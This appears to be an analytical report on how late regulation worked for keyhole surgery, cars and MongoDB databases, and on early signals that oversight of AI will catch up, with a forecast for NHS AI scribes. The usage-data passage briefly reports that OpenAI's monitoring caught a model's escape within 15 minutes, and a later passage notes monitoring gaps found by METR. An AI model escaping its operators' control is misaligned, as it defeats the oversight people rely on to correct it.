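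American surgeons first removed a gallbladder by laparoscopy, or keyhole surgery, in 1988. *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (Tang, 2021) describes how two surgeons from Nashville showed videos of the operation at a congress in October 1989 and offered training courses, which filled up at once. By September 1992 more than 15,000 surgeons had some training in it, and they did about 80% of gallbladder removals this way, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992). Nobody had run a well-controlled trial, and the institutes saw little prospect of one because patients didn't want the old operation.

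Patients wanted laparoscopic surgery because it let them go home after one or two days instead of five and recover in one or two weeks instead of three to six. Their demand contributed to its rapid spread, but Deziel (1995), in *Laparoscopic General Surgery*, also mentions the commercial interests of industry and of medical providers.

*Bile-Duct Injuries, 1989-1993* (Russell, 1996) reviewed the records of 30,211 gallbladder removals in Connecticut, both open and keyhole. Major bile duct injuries rose from 0.04% of operations in 1989 to 0.24% in 1991, then fell to 0.11% in 1993. American surgeons removed about 600,000 gallbladders in 1991, so if Connecticut was typical, the increase of 0.20 percentage points meant 1,200 extra injuries that year. This estimate is rough because the 1989 rate is based on only two or three injuries.

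The professional societies reacted quickly. In 1990 the American College of Surgeons recommended that only surgeons qualified to do the open operation should do the keyhole version. Another society advised hospitals that a short course without supervised practice was not enough training. Neither society could enforce its advice, because each hospital decides which operations its surgeons may perform.

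New York's health department went further after hospitals reported seven alarming cases. Hulka and Levy, in *Teaching and credentialing*, describe these as deaths, while Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, call them "unusual and severe complications". The department collected all reported injuries and estimated that serious ones might be 15 times as common as in open surgery. In June 1992 it issued guidelines requiring surgeons to do at least 15 supervised operations before a hospital let them do the procedure unsupervised. Hulka and Levy knew of no American state that had previously set training guidelines for surgery.

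### Did rules or experience reduce the injuries?

The timing suggests that surgeons' growing experience, more than New York's guidelines, reduced injuries. Connecticut's injury rate peaked in 1991, before New York issued the guidelines, which did not apply in Connecticut. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* cites a study of more than 8,000 operations which estimated that 90% of bile duct injuries would occur in a surgeon's first 30 cases. The 15,000 trained surgeons did 480,000 keyhole operations a year, an average of 32 each. Many of those who started in 1990 had therefore passed their first 30 cases before New York acted.

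These rules came late, but earlier ones might have helped. Researchers in Japan compared eight surgeons who had done ten supervised operations in training with eight who had done only two. Major complications occurred in 0.5% of the first group's later operations and 2% of the second group's. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a supervision rule in 1989 could have prevented many injuries. Gibbs and Auerbach note that nobody knows how much the guidelines influenced hospitals' decisions.

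Researchers also dispute how far the injuries declined. In *Beyond the learning curve*, Halbert, Pagkratis and colleagues found a rate of 0.08% in New York from 2005 to 2010, similar to that of open surgery, which they attributed to experience and better instruments. They counted only injuries that led to surgery on the bile duct. In *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018) pooled 151 studies. The reported injury rate fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in the early 2010s, but the trend disappeared when they adjusted for differences between the studies.

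Surgeons later repeated the pattern with robots. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) found that robot-assisted operations rose from 0.1% to 5.2% of gallbladder removals among Medicare patients between 2010 and 2019. Serious bile duct injuries occurred in 0.7% of the robotic operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole ones. A second analysis, designed to allow for hidden differences between patients, put the rates at 0.4% and 0.2%. According to *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the keyhole injury rate, and 87% of surgeons had fewer than ten in the data.

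*Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) explains that more recent studies of experienced surgeons report rates as low as those of keyhole surgery. Surgeons may have solved the problem a second time by gaining experience, again after early patients were harmed. To prevent such harm, the National Institutes of Health had asked in 1992 for prompt guidelines on other new operations.

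AI users may not improve with practice as surgeons did. A surgeon who cuts a bile duct usually finds out because the patient becomes ill, but a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a chatbot may never learn of it. The next version of the chatbot may also make different mistakes. Hospitals could refuse a surgeon access to the operating theatre, but they can't keep a doctor from using a chatbot on a phone.

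### Car safety standards

Americans owned more than 20 million cars by the late 1920s, but the first federal safety standards did not take effect until 1968, and they applied only to new cars. Between 1966 and 2012, deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from 5.5 to 1.1.

The standards did not cause all of this decline. The same rate had already fallen by 77% between 1921 and 1966, from 24 to 5.5, without any federal standards. Roads, driving habits and medical care had improved, and they kept improving after 1968.

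Kahane (2015), in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, tried to isolate the effect of safety equipment. The study found that this equipment saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives*. Over that period, the death rate of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%.

The equipment and other causes contributed about equally to the fall in the overall rate. About 21,800 people died in cars and light trucks in 2012. Without the equipment, about 49,400 would have died, so it cut deaths by 56%, to 44% of that number. The overall rate fell to 19% of its 1960 level, so other causes alone must have cut it to about 43% of that level, since 0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19.

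The standards account for an even smaller share, because Kahane also counted equipment that manufacturers fitted before they had to. Seat belts saved 329,715 lives, more than half of the total, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. But American manufacturers had made front lap belts standard by the mid-1960s, and in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore a belt. Use rose to 86% by 2012, after most states had made it compulsory. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit. The long decline in deaths makes it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit, but Kahane's model doesn't rule out that it cancelled out some of it.

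Even with these deductions, the standards are the best example of a late rule that worked. Every car built after a standard took effect had to meet it, even if the model was older, and drivers gradually scrapped the rest. The EU AI Act's exemption, by contrast, also covers future sales.

AI harms have no equivalent of crash statistics. Police record nearly every road death, and investigators can often tell whether the driver wore a belt. If a chatbot leads a doctor to miss a diagnosis and the patient dies, the death certificate will list the disease but not the chatbot's role.

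### Databases without passwords

MongoDB, a free database program released in 2009, did not require a password by default, and early versions accepted connections from any computer. A user complained about this in 2012. In April 2014, the developers changed the standard installation packages so that a new database accepted connections only from its own machine. They extended this default to all forms of the program in November 2017. Databases already running kept their old settings until their owners changed them.

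The number of open databases did not fall. John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, found nearly 30,000 in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. In July 2020 ZDNet reported that an attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases, about 47% of those open to the internet, which implies a total of roughly 49,000. Owners had plenty of warning, since attackers had already wiped tens of thousands of databases in 2017.

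In December 2015, Matherly noticed that many of the open databases ran new versions, which came with a safe default, so their owners must have changed it to an unsafe setting. People often need to reach a database from another machine, and the quickest way is to accept connections from every machine. OpenClaw's users could loosen its default in the same way.

These counts don't prove that the new default failed. They begin after the first change, and MongoDB gained many users in the meantime, so the share of open databases may have fallen a great deal.

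The case applies well to agents that people install themselves but poorly to chatbots that run on a company's servers. MongoDB's own hosting service, which opened in 2016, requires a login that customers can't switch off. Anyone can also scan the internet for open databases, but nobody outside a company can scan for employees who paste its files into a chatbot.

### What separates the cases?

The length of the delay explains little about how well late rules worked. Car standards came about 40 years after mass use and preceded a large fall in deaths. MongoDB's developers acted within five years of the first release, but tens of thousands of databases were still open in 2020. Four other differences seem more important.

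| Case | Do old versions disappear? | What does the exemption cover? | Can people count the harm? | Who can change the product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | Slowly | All future production of an existing chemical | Rarely, since illness can take decades | EPA, with a heavy burden of proof |
| Devices | Yes, but successors can inherit defects | Old devices and an easier route for similar ones | Partly, through recalls | Manufacturers and the FDA |
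| Keyhole surgery | Yes, as surgeons gain experience | Surgeons outside New York | Yes | Hospitals, through permission to operate |
| Cars | Yes, as drivers scrap them | Individual old cars | Yes | Manufacturers, under federal standards |
| Databases | Only if owners act | Existing installations | Yes, by scanning | Developers for new copies, owners for running ones |

Open databases are easy to count, but counting them was not enough to reduce the harm, because the people who counted them could not close them. Replacing old databases was not enough either, because owners kept setting up new ones unsafely. Replacing old products reduces harm only if the new ones are safer and stay that way.

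An exemption's scope seems to matter most. An exemption for individual old cars ends when they are scrapped, while one for a chemical covers every tonne that anyone makes later. Some exemptions also have conditions. American gynaecologists set up a scheme in 1994 to accredit keyhole surgeons. Experienced surgeons could skip the future exam, but only if they submitted records of at least 50 difficult keyhole operations or 20 operations inside the womb. Hulka and Levy report that checking the records took more work than expected.

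Five cases are too few to settle the question, and choosing different ones could make late rules look better or worse. The two clearest failures are not independent, since Congress passed both laws in the same year. The outcome measures also differ, so a count of restrictions on chemicals can't be compared with a death rate. With four explanations and only five cases, some combination of the explanations would fit almost any pattern.

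Comparisons within a single case are stronger evidence because more of the conditions stay the same. Under one law, EPA reviewed new chemicals promptly but had reached only 2% of existing ones after almost 18 years. The main difference was that companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, while EPA had to start the review of an existing one itself. The prompt reviews were not necessarily thorough, since GAO found that EPA usually had few or no test data on the new chemicals and predicted their effects with mixed success.

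## Which early signals predict that oversight will catch up?

It took decades to learn which late rules worked for older technologies, but a hospital board or a school district has to judge much sooner whether its oversight of AI is on course to catch up. An early signal helps if people can observe it before the outcome and it is more common where oversight later catches up than where it doesn't.

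Oversight has caught up only if an enforceable duty covers most actual use and someone other than the user checks compliance. Principles, task forces and announcements don't count, because they create no enforceable duty. None of the five settings clearly met this test by December 2026. Federal court filings came closest, followed by OpenAI's internal use of its own models.

### Usage data and people who notice harm

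An overseer with its own usage data doesn't have to wait for users to report how they use AI. Liu suggests tracking how often and how late such data arrive, and what share of deployments they cover. OpenAI's monitoring shows the benefit, since in September 2026 it detected a model's escape within 15 minutes.

GenAI.mil is evidence against this signal. The Pentagon can count users and prompts, but the officials who publish the counts also promote the platform. A prompt count also doesn't show whether a report to Congress was accurate.

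Voluntary surveys are a weaker substitute for usage data because many institutions don't answer. In the 2024 survey behind *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, 57.7% of not-for-profit and government hospitals answered at least one question on AI adoption, compared with 31.3% of hospitals owned by private equity firms.

Harm is also easier to find when the injured party can recognise it and has somewhere to report it. Courts learned of invented citations within months because opposing lawyers could recognise and report them. But finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The number of recorded court cases involving invented citations has kept rising, and the people who found open MongoDB databases had no power to close them.

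### Dates, staff and audits

Binding deadlines, such as those for Ohio's school districts and California's courts, keep institutions from waiting until the technology stabilizes. But lawmakers can postpone them. The European Union delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems only weeks before they were due to start, partly because enforcement authorities weren't ready. A deadline is therefore a stronger signal if the people who will enforce it are already at work.

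Funded staff matter because someone has to do the checking. British GPs became liable for vetting AI scribes, but most practices had no safety officer who could do it. Courts, however, needed no new staff to catch the first fake citations, because clients already paid opposing lawyers to read the filings.

A closed audit recommendation is a more demanding signal than an accepted one, because the auditor decides when the institution has done enough. The Small Business Administration has so far only accepted its inspector general's recommendations on AI, and none of the nine agencies that GAO checked twice had done enough to close GAO's recommendation on their AI inventories. Even a closed recommendation can mislead if it is old. The Pentagon's Inspector General is following up on recommendations that mostly predate GenAI.mil, so managers could complete all of them without anyone examining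 the platform.

### An approved tool that people prefer

If staff like the approved tool, they have less reason to use one their employer can't see. GenAI.mil probably had this effect on some troops, such as an infantry corporal who had only used commercial chatbots before. By contrast, staff at some Australian infrastructure operators kept using public tools when the approved one was less capable or harder to get.

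GenAI.mil also shows the limit of this signal. A popular approved tool makes AI use visible, but someone still has to review what people do with it.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurers could encourage oversight because they lose money when a client's mistakes lead to claims. They might charge more for unreviewed AI use or ask for evidence of checks before selling a policy.

So far, insurers have mostly prepared to exclude AI risk from their policies. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording and is part of the insurance data company Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises them.

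| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create "content or responses". An ordinary office chatbot would fall under it.

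Nobody seems to know how many insurers are adopting these forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI for an extra premium instead, since a policy that excludes it may be hard to sell. The insurer Berkley introduced a much wider exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies even when a client fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

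An insurance exclusion for AI mistakes is a poor sign that oversight will catch up. Once an insurer no longer pays for these mistakes, it has little reason to ask how a client prevents them. The client may become more careful because it now bears the loss, but only if it knows about the exclusion. A premium that depends on the client's controls would be a better signal, because the insurer would have to find out what those controls are.

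The history of cyber insurance suggests that exclusions may be a step toward such premiums. According to the law firm Fenwick, older policies left it unclear whether they covered cyberattacks. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. AI insurance may follow the same path, but general liability policies would still cover only some of the risk, because doctors and lawyers usually insure their professional mistakes separately.

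### Do disasters lead to better rules?

People often expect a scandal to lead to the missing rules. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden calamity that draws attention to a problem and often leads people to demand solutions. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The best-known example of such an event breaking a political deadlock is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a 14-year stalemate over legislation.

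Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda, but that the effect depends on the type of event and on how well the people who work on the issue are organised. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he says some disasters get more attention than others because of media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster and the number of people who speak up.

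Attention doesn't necessarily change policy, however. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years. It compared the number of events, deaths, economic losses and people affected with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not improve their policies more than other countries did.

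The two findings are compatible because Birkland studied how dramatic events change what politicians discuss, while Nohrstedt and colleagues studied whether policy improved after disasters in general. Eight years may also be too short for some laws. The *Exxon Valdez* spill came after years of argument, so Congress already had proposals to vote on.

AI incidents fit this explanation. *Mata v. Avianca* led to sanctions quickly because Judge Castel could apply an existing rule. When two federal judges withdrew faulty orders in 2025, no binding national rule covered judges' own use of AI, and none does now. A useful question after an incident is therefore whether someone with authority has a rule ready to apply. These are only a few examples, though, and earthquakes may be a poor guide to AI.

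### Which states pass AI laws?

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) tested predictors of state AI laws using an event history model, in which a state stays in the data each year until it passes its first AI law. Of 181 AI bills in American states from 2018 to 2022, 27 became law.

States with higher unemployment were less likely to pass an AI law. The paper's supplement reports a coefficient of −0.387 for unemployment in a model of how far bills advanced. If this is a logit model, like the main one, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered a bill's odds of advancing further by about 32%. On the same assumption, the odds were 2.3 times as high in states under full Democratic control as in other states, but that result was significant only at the 10% level. A neighbouring state's AI law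 made no significant difference.

Parinandi and colleagues also found fewer laws when inflation was high. This is weaker evidence, because they used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. With so few years of data, the effect could come from anything else that changed at the same time, such as the pandemic.

The evidence on wealth is contradictory. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025 to find which combinations of conditions go with many or few AI bills. One combination, a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, accounted for between 50% and 75% of high activity. High income combined with a Democratic governor was also associated with high activity. They conclude that a state needs both the capacity and the political will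 to act.

But they measured activity by counting the bills that legislators introduced, and most bills fail. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, legislators had introduced 260 measures by late June 2025 and passed 22. New York had introduced the most, and Texas had passed the most. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a dissertation on state legislation, found that bills were less likely to succeed in states with larger economies and more educated populations.

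This seems to contradict Parinandi and colleagues, who found weak evidence that states with larger economies were more likely to pass an AI law. Both findings can be true if large states introduce many more bills. Suppose a large state introduces 40 bills, each with a 5% chance of passing, and a small one introduces five, each with a 20% chance. If the bills are independent, the large state has an 87% chance of passing at least one, and the small state 67%.

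None of these studies measured enforcement. Parinandi and colleagues' count of AI laws includes a Utah programme that promotes AI cooperation between universities and companies but involves no oversight. The studies can therefore help predict which states will legislate, but not where oversight will catch up.

### Do richer institutions check more?

Some hospital studies offer more direct evidence because they measure whether hospitals test their predictive models. Wealthier hospitals do so more often, and richer American schools were more likely to have AI guidance. But money also helps an institution adopt AI faster, so wealth may not predict that oversight will catch up.

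*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals to compare hospitals that already had generative AI in their records systems with hospitals that planned to add it within a year. Hospitals also reported whether they tested their older predictive models for accuracy and for bias, and whether they monitored those models after introducing them.

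| Hospital characteristic | Change in likelihood of already using generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| Did all three checks on most or all models, compared with one check | 12.1 percentage points lower |
| Operating margin in the top 20% | 5.9 points higher |
| Used predictive models from its records supplier | 22.4 points higher |

The most careful hospitals were slower to adopt AI. But hospitals that did no checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one, so early adoption isn't simply a sign of carelessness. Adoption was more closely linked to a hospital's records supplier than to its finances. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show cause and effect.

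A year later, caution made less difference to whether a hospital used the technology at all. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. But the earlier survey counted only AI inside the records system. On that measure, use rose from 31.5% to 61%, close to the 56% that hospitals' own plans had implied.

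Hospitals' checking of their models improved more slowly. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition in both years and found that the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, while the share that tested for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The health department's higher figures for 2024, 82% and 74%, presumably include hospitals that tested only some models. Over the same year, the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%.

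Prestige is no better a predictor, at least among elite universities. *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education* (Chan, 2026) scored the websites of the world's top 100 universities on 20 AI-related features. Scores had almost no correlation with global rank (about 0.04). But all 100 universities have considerable resources, and the score includes degree programmes and student clubs as well as rules.

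### Scoring the five cases

The scores below are judgements based on what was publicly known in December 2026.

| Signal | AI scribes in England | US schools | US federal court filings | GenAI.mil | OpenAI's internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer controls usage data | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Injured party can detect and report harm | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
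| Binding date or rule already in force | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Funded staff who can check | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Approved alternative people prefer | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Closed audit recommendations | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Insurers price or exclude AI risk | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Has oversight caught up?** | No | No | Unclear | Not clearly | Mostly inside the company, but not from outside |

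Some scores are debatable. Schools get "partly" for a binding date only because of states such as Ohio and Tennessee. GenAI.mil gets "no" because Hegseth ordered staff to start using AI immediately but set no date for checking how they used it. OpenAI gets "partly" for audits because it extended its monitoring after METR found gaps, although METR is an outside evaluator without the powers of a government auditor.

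If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, OpenAI scores 4.5, court filings 3.5, AI scribes and GenAI.mil 2 each, and schools 0.5. The two highest scores belong to the two cases where oversight came closest to catching up, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the outcomes were already known when the scores were given.

### What could people see in July 2025?

AI scribes in England are a fairer test, because the record shows what people knew a year before the MHRA published its guidance in July 2026.

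In July 2025 the one encouraging signal was NHS England's recent order to stop using non-compliant scribes. Most of the others were discouraging. NHS England had no reliable count of the scribes in use, many practices couldn't do the checks they were liable for, and doctors had no official list of compliant products. No public investigation of scribes had begun.

A forecaster could reasonably, and correctly, have concluded that oversight would not catch up within a year. But nothing in the signals indicated what the MHRA would later decide about tools that only summarise.

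Hindsight also affects the score for injured parties. Healthwatch England's poll on whether patients notice scribes came out in 2026, so a forecaster in July 2025 could only have guessed that patients would have trouble noticing errors.

### Why five cases can't establish prediction

Someone who ignored every signal and always predicted failure would also have been right about the scribes. A signal is useful only if it predicts better than this rule. Testing that requires some clear successes, and the table contains none.

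With so few cases, a signal can also match the outcomes by chance. Suppose one of five cases succeeds, and a coin toss decides whether each of seven signals is present in each case. A given signal has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. The chance that at least one of the seven matches all five is 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. If one mismatch is acceptable, the chance rises to 1 − (26/32)⁷, or about 77%.

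The cases aren't a random sample either. They are well documented, often because a regulator, judge or journalist was already paying attention. Cases that nobody investigated are missing, and those may have had the weakest oversight.

To test these signals properly, researchers would need to score many similar institutions before anyone knew the outcome. They could record the signals for 200 school districts in 2027, publish the scores, and find out in 2029 which districts had an enforceable rule and someone checking compliance. The annual hospital survey could support a similar study, because it already asks many of the same hospitals about their use and testing of AI.

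### Misleading signals

Several popular measures of progress are easy to count but say little about whether anyone checks AI use:

- *Task forces and committees.* All 100 universities in Chan's study had an AI task force, but only 12 had a senior executive responsible for AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found AI committees in 31 American states, of which 18 had published a report. They cite Parinandi and colleagues as evidence that states with such committees pass more consumer protection laws, but that paper's models of state adoption didn't include AI committees.
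- *Policies and guidance documents.* At least 34 states and Puerto Rico have issued AI guidance for schools, according to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026). Many teachers still have no guidance for particular tasks. A new document may also owe more to other states' documents than to local conditions, since much of the vocabulary is the same.
- *Training attendance.* Training did not stop careless use among the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, or reliance on wrong advice among the doctors in the Pakistani trial.
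- *Users' declarations.* Some federal judges contradicted themselves about their own AI use within a single survey. Promises to behave well have a similar weakness. Amin and colleagues cite research in which codes of ethics failed to change decisions unless something enforced them.
- *A lack of reported incidents.* This can mean that a tool is safe or that nobody can trace the harm, as some Australian infrastructure operators overlooked.

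These measures can help, since a committee may write a good rule and people need training to follow one. But an institution can have all of them while its staff use AI without any independent check.

### A forecast for AI scribes in England

The signals for AI scribes are somewhat better than in July 2025 because there is now a supplier registry, a safety investigation in hospitals and a planned consultation on medical device rules. But suppliers still certify themselves, and nobody knows how many unlisted scribes are in use.

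Independent accuracy tests would be a large step towards catching up. NHS England could require them fairly quickly by making them a condition of its registry, as it once did with Class I registration. But it has since relaxed that condition, and the NHS is promoting scribes. Changing device law would probably take longer than a 2027 consultation allows.

There is therefore about an 85% chance that on 31 December 2027 no binding rule will require an independent accuracy test of every AI scribe in use in the English NHS. The forecast is wrong if a rule that meets all of these conditions is in force on that date:

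- It covers scribes that only transcribe or summarise, as well as those that suggest diagnoses.
- It requires someone other than the supplier and the clinicians who use the scribe to test the accuracy of its notes.
- Breaking it has a consequence, such as removal from the registry or an order to stop using the scribe.

A pilot project, a consultation or a recommendation doesn't count.
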